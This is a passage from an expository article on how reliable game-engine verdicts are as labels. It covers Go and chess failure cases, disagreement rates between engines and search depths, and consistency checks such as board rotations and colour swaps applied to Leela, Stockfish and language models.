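Zahavy and colleagues then had a smaller, quickly trained AlphaZero start half its self-play games from these and other hard positions, without giving it the answers. Its score on the Penrose set rose from 4% to 96%. When they trained it on 36 positions and tested it on 17 others chosen at random, it got 15 right, but when the 17 test positions all belonged to a family missing from the training, it got only 2 right. The network could evidently represent why one kind of fortress is a draw but could not apply that reason to another kind, much as KataGo learned to handle some large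 rings but not the next variation.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

The best-known engine error in Go is probably AlphaGo's in its fourth game against Lee Sedol in 2016. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AlphaGo had not anticipated Lee's 78th move, made an error after it and lost the game, its only defeat of the match. Commentators called Lee's move brilliant.

The game shows that an opponent can cause an engine to make a mistake by finding a move it did not predict, as would happen if the engine gave that move a low prior. It is weaker evidence about how AlphaGo's search failed, because DeepMind never released the program. Outsiders cannot run a larger search on the position or play the critical moves and see when the evaluation changes, as the researchers did with Leela on Plaskett's puzzle.

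### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron

In 1713, the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled the Igo Hatsuyoron, a collection of 183 Go problems. Problem 120 fills the whole board. Its central feature is a hanezeki, in which one player has a huge string of stones with a single liberty left, but the opponent cannot capture it at once without losing a larger fight.

Ordinary engines made almost no progress on this problem. David Wu, KataGo's creator, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that a large string with one liberty is nearly always capturable in normal games, so the network badly misjudges the exception. Thomas Redecker, one of three amateurs who had studied the problem together for years, also points to a limit of the search on his website, Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019). The search can read out a line and record its result, but the network learns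 nothing from it and evaluates the hanezeki in the next line from scratch.

Wu therefore trained KataGo on the problem for a week, using 28 graphics processors. As he reports in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or from positions in known analysis of it. He did not give KataGo anyone's opinion about the best moves. He also adjusted one side's compensation points to make each starting position look even, so an error of a point or two could decide the game.

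By the end of the week, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found. One, a strange-looking move called the guzumi, appeared only in the last few days. KataGo also found three new moves in the main line. In the best human solution Black won by 3 points, but with the new moves White seemed to win by 1 or 2. Wu noted that some evaluations were still far off, and that KataGo sometimes needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

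In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i describes a longer project that followed, in which he trained KataGo for 11 months on two consumer graphics cards. He regularly sent new versions to Redecker, who looked for positions that they evaluated incorrectly. Friday9i added those positions to the training, KataGo learned to handle them, and Redecker looked for more. Redecker's forum profile gives his rank as 1 kyu, far below a professional's, but he only had to suggest a position or a move that deserved a closer look, and playing it out could then show whether he was right. Wu thinks that for a while people and KataGo together were slightly better at the problem than either alone.

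In February 2022 the group published a main line of 205 moves in which White wins by one point, or by two if Black has already lost a stone when the problem begins. KataGo had found the line in less than four months and kept it for the next seven, but according to the Igo Hatsuyōron 120 website, a crucial move may still have been missed. In January 2025 Redecker reported in the forum thread *The most difficult problem ever. Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2024) that games between two specially trained networks had produced further lines that seemed to be valid solutions. Ordinary engines' original verdicts were clearly poor, but the correct score remains unproven.

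### Why cases give no error rate

Most of these positions became known because an engine failed on them. One confirmed failure proves that a type of error exists, but even a list of 100 wouldn't show how often the engine is wrong, because nobody records how many positions it judged correctly. The rate could be one wrong label in a thousand or one in a billion.

The five test sets that Zahavy and colleagues used show how much depends on selection. These are the percentages that Stockfish 15 solved:

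| Test set | Positions | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Hard Lichess puzzles | 560 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 79.6 | 87.6 |
| Challenge | 15 | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| Penrose | 53 | 42.3 | 56.6 |

The lowest scores come from the two sets that the researchers assembled to confuse engines. The Lichess puzzles were also chosen for difficulty. Stockfish 15 had failed on all of them with a small search budget, but it solved nearly every one with more time. Zahavy and colleagues point out that Stockfish had verified the solutions in the two highest-scoring sets, so any error it made there could have become part of the answer key.

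Single positions are also a poor basis for ranking engines. Stockfish does better than Leela on Plaskett's puzzle but worse on the fortresses from the tournament games. Monroe and Chalmers trained the network Leela used in their example, so they had some reason to choose a game that showed it at its best. The 2025 fortress comes from a match that Stockfish won.

Cases also go out of date as engines improve. In 1994 Pierre Nolot posted 11 positions from real games that seemed beyond the chess programs of the time, and modern engines solve them almost immediately. The Chess.com article *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* warns that its examples will give different results with different engines and search depths.

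## Disagreement between engines, versions and search budgets

When two engines give different results for the same position, at least one of them is wrong. Anyone can find such cases without knowing the exact values, by running two engines, or one engine at two search budgets, on a million middlegame positions and counting the differences. The count sets a minimum for the engines' average error rate but no useful maximum.

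### What a disagreement rate implies

Suppose two engines label every position as either a win for White or not a win. Engine 1 is wrong on a fraction e₁ of the positions and engine 2 on a fraction e₂. The shared error rate, c, is the fraction on which both are wrong. With only two possible labels, two wrong labels always match, so the engines disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. Engine 1 alone is wrong on e₁ − c of the positions and engine 2 alone on e₂ − c. Adding these gives the disagreement rate:

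d = e₁ + e₂ − 2c

The mean error rate is therefore

(e₁ + e₂)/2 = d/2 + c

If two engines disagree on 4% of positions, their mean error rate is at least 2%, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. In a set of 1,000 positions, that means 40 disagreements. Each engine might be wrong on 20 positions, with no overlap, or on 220, with 200 of them in common. The minimum applies only to the mean, since one engine could be wrong in all 40 disagreements and the other never wrong.

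If the two engines' errors were independent, the share of positions both get wrong, c, would equal the product of their error rates, e₁ × e₂. Two equally accurate engines that disagreed on 4% of positions would then each have an error rate of about 2.04%. This estimate depends on the errors being independent, and the disagreement rate does not show whether they are.

With three labels (win, draw and loss), both engines can also be wrong in different ways, for example if one labels a drawn position a win and the other labels it a loss. If b is the fraction of positions where the engines make different errors, and c is now only the fraction where they make the same error, the mean error rate is d/2 + b/2 + c, which is still at least half the disagreement rate.

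Disagreement over the best move does not imply a minimum error rate, because two different moves can both preserve the exact value. In the forum exchange *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?*, Ferdy and Laskos (2019) suppose that 60% of positions have one correct move and 40% have two. Two perfect players who choose at random between equally good moves would then agree 60 + 40/2 = 80% of the time and disagree on the other 20% without either making a mistake. Another participant, Uri Blass, suspected that most positions in real games have more than two correct moves, in which case perfect players might agree less than half the time.

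### Changes of best move with depth

An engine's best move can also change when it searches one ply deeper. Heinz (1998) repeated an earlier experiment on the program Crafty with his own program, DarkThought. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, the two programs still found a new best move in 16% of searches on average. Between 30% and 50% of the new moves were "fresh ideas", Heinz's term for moves that the program had not preferred at any earlier depth. He found no conclusive evidence that the changes would stop with deeper search, though DarkThought's rate fell to 13.7% at the fourteenth ply.

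A larger experiment later showed a clear decline. *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) reports searches by several programs of more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches, at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. This table shows the percentage of positions in which each of two programs changed its best move from one ply to the next. "Level" positions had a final evaluation between 0 and +1 pawn, and "won" positions had +2 or more.

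| Depth | Crafty, level | Crafty, won | Rybka 2, level | Rybka 2, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.0 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 32.3 | 26.6 | 25.4 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 14.5 |
| 12 | 23.2 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 12.2 |

How often a program changes its move depends on the positions as well as the program, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Stronger programs changed their moves less often, and the four programs that Guid tested ranked in the same order by stability as by rating. But stability does not prove accuracy. Guid gives the example of a program that always chooses the first legal move in alphabetical order, which would pick the same move at every depth and play terribly.

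A change of move does not prove a mistake either. In level positions at 12 plies, a third of Crafty's changes went back to the move it had chosen two plies earlier. Another third, or about 7.5% of all searches, went to a move it had not chosen at any shallower depth. Much of the switching was probably between moves of nearly equal value.

These percentages do not apply to modern engines, partly because a ply of search depth no longer means the same thing. Stockfish cuts many lines short and, as *Chess AI* explains, searches promising ones beyond the nominal depth, so increasing the depth by one ply does not extend every line by one ply.

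### Evaluations at different depths

*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) used Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate every starting position in Chess960, a variant of chess with 960 possible arrangements of the pieces behind the pawns. At depth 30, the average evaluation was +0.33 pawns, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and 959 of the 960 evaluations favoured White.

The average and spread of the evaluations were stable across search depths, but the extreme values were not. At depth 10, the three highest evaluations were +5.89, +3.41 and +2.19. The highest evaluation was about +1.16 at depth 15 and +0.81 at depth 30. None of the top three positions at depth 10 remained in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. The position rated highest at depth 30 fell to about +0.5 at depth 40.

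If every evaluation above +1.00 counts as a win, at least three of the 960 starting positions were wins at depth 10 and none were at depth 30. Three positions out of 960 is a disagreement rate of only 0.3%, but anyone looking for the most unequal starting position at depth 10 would have picked one of them. The highest of 960 imprecise evaluations probably has a large error in White's favour. The evaluations at depth 40 are not exact either, so it is still unknown whether any of the 960 positions is a win.

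Some changes in evaluation with search depth don't correct any error. In Guid's experiment, Crafty's average evaluation of won positions rose from 2.64 pawns at 3 plies to 3.68 at 12, while its average for level positions rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. A deeper search reaches more of the material that the winning side will eventually gain. The same winning position can therefore fall below a fixed threshold at one depth and above it at another, so labels should come from a single depth or use thresholds fitted to each depth.

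Guid suggests detecting fortresses by checking whether an engine's evaluations stop growing as it searches deeper. He had Rybka search 20 known fortresses at depths from 2 to 20 plies, and its evaluations stopped growing, whereas in a real win they normally keep rising. In this case, close agreement between search budgets suggests that the engine's verdict may be wrong.

### Labels that depend on the clock

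A search with a depth limit gives the same result on any computer if the engine uses one thread and starts with empty memory, but a search with a time limit can give different results on different computers. Mészáros and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to use an engine to grade their network. The ChessBench labels came from 50-millisecond searches, so nobody can reliably regenerate them on a different machine.

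They therefore compared Stockfish 17, at several limits, with two sets of stored answers. One consisted of the first moves of 1,000 Lichess puzzle solutions, all from positions with promoted pieces. The other consisted of the ChessBench labels for 100 ordinary test positions. The table gives the percentage of matching moves:

| Limit for Stockfish 17 | Puzzle solutions | ChessBench labels |
|---|---|---|
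| 0.05 seconds | 98.8 | 61 |
| 0.5 seconds | 99.2 | 62 |
| 1 second | 99.2 | 63 |
| 1.5 seconds | 99.4 | 63 |
| Depth 10 | 97.2 | 52 |
| Depth 15 | 98.8 | 62 |
| Depth 20 | 99.2 | 63 |
| Depth 30 | 99.4 | 64 |

Mészáros and colleagues graded at depth 20 because it did almost as well as depth 30 and took much less time. With only 100 ChessBench positions, a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be chance, and a measured agreement of 63% is compatible with a true figure between about 53% and 72%.

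Much of the 37% disagreement between Stockfish 17 and the ChessBench labels on ordinary positions probably comes from moves of nearly equal value, including the ties that ChessBench broke arbitrarily. This would explain why they agree around 99% of the time on puzzles, which normally have only one good move. If every disagreement involved a mistake, their average error rate on ordinary positions would be at least 18.5%, which is hard to believe of engines this strong. The engine version and search method also differ, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

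The high score on puzzles is not proof of accuracy either, since Stockfish also checked the puzzle solutions.

Mészáros and colleagues also note that Stockfish does not always give the same answer twice, and they partly attribute this to its neural network. But the network always returns the same number for a given position. More likely causes are the time limit, the use of several threads, and results left in memory from earlier searches.

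### Ranking openings by self-play

Researchers can also label a position by having an engine play it out many times. Flick and colleagues tested how reliable such labels are for chess openings. Stockfish 15.1 played 17,400 games against itself at three reduced strengths. The games started from ten first moves for White and ten of Black's replies to 1.e4, with 290 games per opening at each strength. White's most successful first move was 1.e4 at the lowest strength, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest.

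The statistical tests found no reliable evidence that the best opening depends on playing strength, although the results look that way. A win rate of 45% measured over 290 games has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 290), or 2.9 percentage points. If the openings' true win rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the noise is about as large as the real differences. In simulations based on that assumption, the opening with the highest score was truly the best of the ten only 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening.

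1.d3 seemed to be the weakest first move, winning 40.0% of its games compared with 46.9% for the others. The difference remained significant after a correction for picking the worst of ten moves. In new games, 1.d3 won 37.4% and the others won 40.0%, a smaller gap that could easily be chance. Selection probably exaggerated the original result, as it did the extreme Chess960 evaluations.

The computer and software used to run the games also seem to affect the results. The original games allowed 10 milliseconds per move on a shared server. When Flick and colleagues used the same engine settings on a laptop, with a new program to run the games, draws at the lowest strength rose from 1.1% to 18.8%. They could not tell whether the hardware or the new program was responsible. For later games, they replaced the time limit with a fixed 3,000 nodes per move and used Stockfish 19.

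The same method did find the only winning first move in Connect Four, which is the centre column. When a weak program played itself, the first player won 63.1% of games after starting in the centre and between 32.1% and 45.2% after starting in the other columns. Self-play can therefore identify a good move when its advantage is large enough.

None of these chess games used Stockfish at full strength, and the reduced settings make its choices partly random. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports almost 100,000 different positions after White's tenth move in 100,000 games played at a setting of 1500 Elo. Repeating a search at such settings may well give a different verdict.

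### Successive versions

A new version can change an engine's choices as much as a different search budget can. In a 2019 analysis on the website Rebel13, Chris Whittington compared versions of Stockfish on 8,238 positions, searching only one ply so that the move depended almost entirely on the evaluation function. Versions about one year apart chose the same move 74% of the time, and versions five years apart did so 50% of the time. Versions nine years apart agreed 39% of the time, about as often as apparently unrelated engines, which agreed 35% to 40% of the time.

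These versions came before Stockfish adopted a neural network, and they would probably agree more with a normal search. Sample output on another Rebel13 page shows a root-mean-square difference of about 60, presumably in centipawns, between the evaluations of two later versions, Stockfish 12 and 13. A few positions with very large evaluations may account for much of that difference.

Differences between raw evaluations often disappear when researchers convert the evaluations to wins, draws or losses. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* lists ten programs' evaluations of one position from a 1914 game, all at 12 plies. They range from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, and two versions of the program Shredder differ by 0.35 pawns. With thresholds at one pawn in either direction, all ten evaluations count as draws.

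### Can a weaker engine rank stronger players?

Guid and Bratko used Crafty to compare fourteen world chess champions by how much their moves lost on average according to its evaluations. Many readers objected because Crafty, with a rating of about 2620, was weaker than many of the players. Guid answers with a simple model. A player finds the best move with probability P and the engine finds it with probability P_C. Each position also has N inferior moves, and a player or engine that misses the best move is equally likely to choose any of them. The engine marks the player's move as correct if both choose the best move or both choose the same inferior one:

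P′ = P · P_C + (1 − P)(1 − P_C) / N

Suppose three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the engine finds it 70% of the time (P_C = 0.7), and N is 10. The engine will give the players scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are too low, but the order is right. Each extra percentage point of true accuracy adds P_C − (1 − P_C)/N points to the score, here 0.67. This is positive whenever P_C exceeds 1/(N + 1), so with enough positions the engine will rank the players correctly if it does better than random choice.

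The results partly support the model. At every depth tested, Crafty, Shredder and two versions of Rybka scored José Raúl Capablanca better than the other champions as a group, and Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz worse. But Crafty found statistically reliable differences between only about half of the pairs of champions. It ranked Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3 did the opposite. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that the ranking varied with search depth, and that an engine may favour players whose style resembles its own.

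The model assumes that the player's mistakes are independent of the engine's. If the 70% player made exactly the same mistakes as the engine, that player would score 100% and rank far above the 90% player. A system trained on an engine's labels may well copy that engine's mistakes, whereas Capablanca could not have copied Crafty's. Even where the assumption holds, a correct ranking does not make the individual labels reliable, since the engine in the example is wrong on 30% of positions.

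### Which verdict to believe

When two search budgets give different verdicts, the verdict from the larger one is usually the better choice. Guid recalls an early experiment in which Ken Thompson played two copies of his program Belle against each other, and the copy that searched one ply deeper scored 80%. For labels with two possible values, the disagreement formula shows that if engine 1 is the better engine, it is still wrong in a fraction (e₁ − c)/d of the disagreements.

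Suppose a deep search is wrong on 1% of positions, a shallow one on 4%, and both on 0.5%. They disagree on 4% of positions, and the deep search is wrong in one of every eight disagreements. Using the deep search's labels for every position lowers the error rate from 4% to 1%. Half of the remaining errors are in positions where the two searches agree, so checking the disagreements would not find them. More search can also reduce accuracy, as it did for KataGo on some endgame problems.

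When engines disagree about the best move, the gap between the two moves' evaluations gives some idea of whether the choice matters. Ferdy and Laskos used a standard set of quiet positions, chosen because they seemed to offer several good moves. Stockfish rated its two best moves within 25 centipawns of each other in 60% of these positions, and at least a pawn apart in only 6.5%. A disagreement in the first group is weak evidence of a mistake. But a small gap does not prove that both moves are equally good. In the Kc3 endgame, Leela's network gave similar estimates to a move that won and a move that only drew.

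### Agreement between related engines

If two engines each had an error rate of 2% and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on one position in 2,500. Agreement would then be strong evidence that a label was right. In practice, engines built or trained in similar ways tend to make similar choices, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

In the same forum exchange, Ferdy and Laskos published a comparison of twelve engines and versions, each given 100 milliseconds per position. Three Leela networks from separate training runs agreed with one another 71% to 75% of the time. Stockfish 10 agreed with a later development version 63% of the time and with the Leela networks 49% to 50%. Using the same training method apparently made separate networks more alike than successive versions of Stockfish. With so little time, Leela mostly plays its policy network's first choice, so longer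 searches might give a different result. Many of the shared choices must have been good moves, but some were probably mistakes.

Separate programs can also become more alike. Rebel13 found that when Shredder gained 325 Elo between versions 12 and 13, its agreement with Stockfish 7 rose from 45% to 65%. When Houdini gained 180 Elo between versions 4 and 5, its agreement with Stockfish 7 rose from 40% to 62%. The Chess Programming Wiki lists similar evaluation ideas, similar tuning or training, and copied code as possible reasons for high agreement. Two improving programs might also agree more because both find the best move more often. However, Hair's *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections* found that Stockfish and Philou chose the same move more than 60% of the time although they were about 550 Elo apart, so high agreement does not require similar strength.

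Engines can agree and still be wrong, as Go engines' shared weakness with large cyclic groups shows. Guid describes a similar case in chess, a position in which every leading program of the time chose to capture the black queen with a knight. Black then recaptures with a pawn, which closes the position and creates a fortress, so the game is a draw. White could have won by leaving the queen alone and slowly bringing up the king to help attack a weak pawn. Comparing more of those programs would have made the wrong move look more certain.

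## Testing verdicts for logical consistency

A single engine can also contradict itself. Suppose it gives White a 70% chance of winning one position and a 20% chance of winning another that is equivalent under the rules, such as the same pieces on a rotated board. At least one of those evaluations is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this principle to look for errors in systems whose individual answers people cannot judge. They write it as

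P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In chess, x₁ and x₂ are positions and f(x) is the engine's verdict on x. P is a relation between the two positions that a person can confirm, such as x₂ being x₁ rotated by 180 degrees. Q is the relation that must then hold between their exact values, such as equality. If P holds but the verdicts don't satisfy Q, at least one verdict is wrong. An engine that passes every check may still make errors.

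The size of a violation also sets a minimum for the size of the error. If both positions have the exact value v, then

|f(x₁) − v| + |f(x₂) − v| ≥ |f(x₁) − f(x₂)|

so two evaluations that differ by 0.5 include at least one that is off by 0.25 or more.

Programmers call this approach metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose output is impractical to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If it reports a distance of 34 from c to a, checking that no shorter route exists may be too much work. But the distance from a to c must also be 34, and so must the sum of the distances from c to a stop on the route and from that stop to a. These extra queries expose an error in the paper's example of a faulty program. With one-way streets, however, the return distance can differ even when the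 program is correct, so the tester has to know which relations hold.

### Four checks for chess

Fluri and colleagues tested chess engines with four consistency relations, one of which uses forced moves. When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the position's exact value. Leela scores each position for the side to move, so its score after a forced move should be the earlier score with the opposite sign.

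Another check rotates or reflects the board. This doesn't change a position's exact value if there are no pawns and no castling rights, because the other pieces move the same way however the board is turned or reflected. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires the king and a rook to be on their original squares. A square board allows three rotations and four reflections.

Swapping the colours works as a test for any position. The tester reflects the board from top to bottom, gives each side's pieces and castling rights to the other, and changes whose turn it is. The player to move in the new position has exactly the same prospects as the player to move in the original.

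The fourth check plays the engine's recommended move and compares the evaluations before and after it. A best move preserves the position's exact value by definition, so the evaluation should hardly change. If it changes more than slightly, either an evaluation or the recommended move is wrong. Some drift is normal because engine scores estimate uncertain results that become clearer as the game goes on. Fluri and colleagues estimate this drift at around 1/N, where N is the number of plies left. With 80 plies left, that is about 0.01 on Leela's scale from −1 to +1, well below 0.05, the smallest gap they counted.

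### Leela at 400 nodes

The researchers ran Leela 0.29 with 400 nodes per position and settings that made its results almost perfectly repeatable. For three of the checks they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in such games, so for rotations and reflections they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces, giving both sides the same four. They compared several transformed versions of each board and recorded the largest gap. The table shows the percentage of positions with a gap above each size:

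| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 | <0.01 |
| Recommended move | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| Forced move | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | <0.01 |
| Colour swap | 0.4 | 0.01 | <0.01 | 0 |

Gaps above 0.25 appeared in about 1,200 of the rotated or reflected positions but only about 40 of the colour-swapped ones. The first figure is higher partly because it uses the largest of several gaps for each position, and perhaps partly because such positions are rare in Leela's training. Colour swaps also cause fewer gaps because Leela's network receives every board from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the colours changes almost nothing in the input. Passing the colour-swap check is therefore weak evidence that an evaluation is right.

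Some individual failures were very large. In the published examples, rotating or mirroring a board changed the estimated winning chances by up to 69%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, Re8. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because White had a chance to force mate.

In a comment on *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, a forum post that presents the research, a chess player objected to the small search budget. He found that in one mirrored example, a few seconds of search removed the contradiction: his own copy of Leela found the winning rook move in both versions after about 12,000 nodes. He also doubted that Leela was superhuman with so few nodes, but withdrew that second objection after talking to one of the researchers, who cited a rough estimate of 3000 Elo for a 2021 version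 with 100 nodes.

### How much search helps

Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of search by repeating the recommended-move check with budgets from 1 to 3,200 nodes:

| Nodes | Above 0.05 (%) | Above 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 19.5 | 0.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.5 | 0.06 |
| 3,200 | 6.5 | 0.03 |

Labels taken straight from the network, which corresponds to a single node, would be much less consistent than labels from even a short search. Further search reduces failures more slowly. Searching eight times as many nodes, 3,200 instead of 400, cut failures by a factor of 3 for gaps above 0.05 and by about 6.6 for gaps above 0.25. The failure rate falls roughly as a power of the node count. If that trend continued, a tenfold reduction would take about 80 times as much search at the 0.05 threshold and about 12 times as much at the 0.25 threshold.

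Random testing is inefficient when failures are this rare, so the team also tried a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by the gap between Leela's evaluations of the board and of its 180-degree rotation. In each generation, it kept the boards with the largest gaps, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes. It started again after at most 20 generations.

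With Leela at 1,600 nodes and 50,000 positions for each method, random testing found gaps above 0.75 in about five positions (0.01%). The genetic search found them in 0.09% of positions, and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. Some of these positions are probably close variants of one another. The genetic search was worse at finding small errors, with gaps above 0.05 in only about 9% of its positions, compared with 15% of the random ones. Like a trained adversary's wins, its results show that errors exist but can't be used as an error rate.

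### Stockfish

The appendix to the same paper applies the four checks to Stockfish 15.1, which at that time could evaluate positions either with its neural network or with an older function written by hand. Fluri and colleagues gave each version enough search to match Leela at 400 nodes. The network version needed about 81,000 nodes and the handwritten one about 4.1 million. They also ran the handwritten version with only 81,000 nodes. These are the percentages of positions with a gap above 0.25:

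| Check | Network, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 4.1 million | Handwritten, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 3.6 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| Recommended move | 5.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Forced move | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Colour swap | 4.7 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

These rates are mostly far above Leela's, but this doesn't show that Leela is more consistent, because the two engines' scores are scaled differently. The researchers converted Stockfish's centipawns into winning chances with Stockfish's own formula, which reaches 100% as soon as a win is likely enough. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced mate. Stockfish's scores therefore lie closer to the ends of the scale, which widens the gaps between them.

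Within Stockfish, consistency seems to depend more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluation function. The version with a handwritten evaluation function was more consistent than the network version on every check when it searched 50 times as many nodes, but it lost that advantage on most checks when both searched the same number. Consistency is also a poor guide to playing strength. At 81,000 nodes, the network version would win most games against the handwritten one, yet the two were about equally consistent on colour swaps and recommended moves.

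### The dispute over Stockfish

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) aimed instead to find faults in chess programs. They tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations from the expected behaviour for every relation they tried. They also applied the method to Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

One of their relations requires that a position should not get worse for a player when one of that player's pieces is replaced by a stronger one, such as a rook by a queen. This is usually true, but not always. A queen can leave the opponent without a legal move, which is a draw by stalemate, in a position where a rook would have won. A violation therefore does not prove an error, though Stockfish violated this relation least.

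Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the work in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025). They used the original tolerances, one for the absolute gap between two evaluations x and y, and one for the relative gap:

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

A pair of evaluations counts as a violation only if its absolute and relative gaps both exceed their tolerances. Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns differ by 100 centipawns, but their relative gap is only 0.05, and both describe an easily won position. Evaluations of 50 and 150 also differ by 100 centipawns, but their relative gap is 0.5. At the original search depth of 10 plies, 30.9% of colour-swapped pairs exceeded tolerances of 10 centipawns and 0.05, and 10.5% exceeded looser tolerances of 100 centipawns and 0.5. These figures are close to those in the original study.

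Martin and colleagues then questioned the conditions of the test. The four titled chess players they interviewed all considered depth 10 too shallow for any use, and those who gave a figure for serious analysis wanted a depth of about 25 to 30. The original positions included random arrangements, endgames and checkmate problems as well as positions from real games.

Deeper search reduced violations substantially only when the positions were also realistic. On the original positions, searching to depth 15 or 20 raised the rate of colour-swap violations by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the tolerances and slightly lowered the rate for reflections. On the roughly 600 of those positions that came from real games, going from depth 10 to depth 20 lowered the colour-swap rate by an average of 7.7 points. On 21,000 positions from Lichess games, searched to depth 20, left-right reflections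 produced violations in an average of 3.4% of cases, and in almost none when the absolute tolerance was above 30 centipawns.

They also searched 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every one the violations stopped beyond some depth. They conclude that such a depth always exists, which is a strong claim to base on 200 positions. The depth also differs from one position to the next, so the finding doesn't help anyone choose a search depth in advance.

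### Why the order of moves matters

Martin and colleagues traced many of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish searches moves. The program lists the legal moves in an arbitrary order, and reflecting the board changes that order. Plain alpha-beta search would return the same value whatever the order, but Stockfish may return a different one because it searches moves late in the list less deeply and skips some of them.

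To test this explanation, they modified Stockfish to list corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this removed the gap in 95% of the random positions that had one and in 64% to 68% of those from Lichess. At depth 20, it removed the gap in only about 10% of the random positions and 5% of the Lichess ones, although about half of the gaps shrank to less than 0.4 pawns. Move order therefore explains the contradictions well at depth 10 but only partly at depth 20.

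The very large gaps at depth 20 usually arose because Stockfish found a forced mate in one position and missed it in the equivalent one. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of those from Lichess. Many of these positions were probably so one-sided that both evaluations indicated a win anyway.

The researchers call the behaviour a feature, not a bug. A fixed order for equivalent positions would slow the program down without making it play better, so they conclude that these tests are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

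Méndez and colleagues showed that Stockfish at depth 10 often gives incompatible evaluations of equivalent positions, and a replication confirmed it. The replication also showed that these contradictions don't point to a programming mistake and that more search usually removes them in realistic positions. They are still errors in the engine's verdicts. If a contradiction disappears with deeper search, most likely one of the shallow evaluations was wrong and the deeper search corrected it. Someone who plays chess with the engine can let it search longer, but a dataset keeps whatever evaluation the engine returned when its search stopped.

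In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish 15 evaluated the position at +0.66 for White at depth 20. With the colours swapped, it should have returned −0.66, but it returned −2.17. If evaluations beyond one pawn count as wins, the first verdict is a draw and the second is a win for the player who originally had White. At medium tolerances, the two evaluations were compatible at every depth from 12 to 19, incompatible at 20, 22 and 24, and compatible again from 25 to 30. Mészáros and colleagues used depth 20 to grade their chess network, so it is not unusually shallow for research.

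### Reference values from depth 10

Hu and colleagues used even shallower searches to test six language models as chess evaluators. They compared the models' answers with those of Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10, or at depth 12 for positions with a forced move. They also rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions to check whether each model's answers stayed consistent.

Because Stockfish can contradict itself at this depth, the paper excludes rotated and mirrored pairs if the engine's two evaluations differ by more than 80 centipawns, and colour-swapped pairs if they differ by more than 60. This removes the engine's visible contradictions, but a pair stays in the data if Stockfish makes the same error on both boards.

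The forced-move positions had no such filter. When Hu and colleagues re-analysed them at depth 18, they found that 224 of the models' 2,179 ordinary scores, or about 10%, were for positions in which one side could force mate. Stockfish had found none of these mates at depth 12, so a model that correctly reported one would have appeared wrong. On this set, 297 of the 437 numerical answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash indicated a mate, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be correct.

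Shallow reference values affect the study's main result less, because it compares each model with itself. Each model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the 500 rotated pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal, for instance after misreading it as having two kings on one side.

In 223 of the rotation test's pairs, the original position had castling rights that the rotated one lost, so the two were not strictly equivalent. This flaw can't explain the result, because even if all of the best model's consistent answers (at most 53) came from the 277 strictly equivalent pairs, it would still have failed on at least 224 of them.

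### Errors that the checks miss

An engine that scored every position as 0 would pass all four checks but be useless. Realistic errors can pass them too. In the drawn fortress that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Stockfish's evaluation stayed far too high move after move, so playing its recommended moves would have revealed little. Rotating a Go board would probably not expose KataGo's weakness with cyclic groups either, because the groups stay cyclic when rotated.

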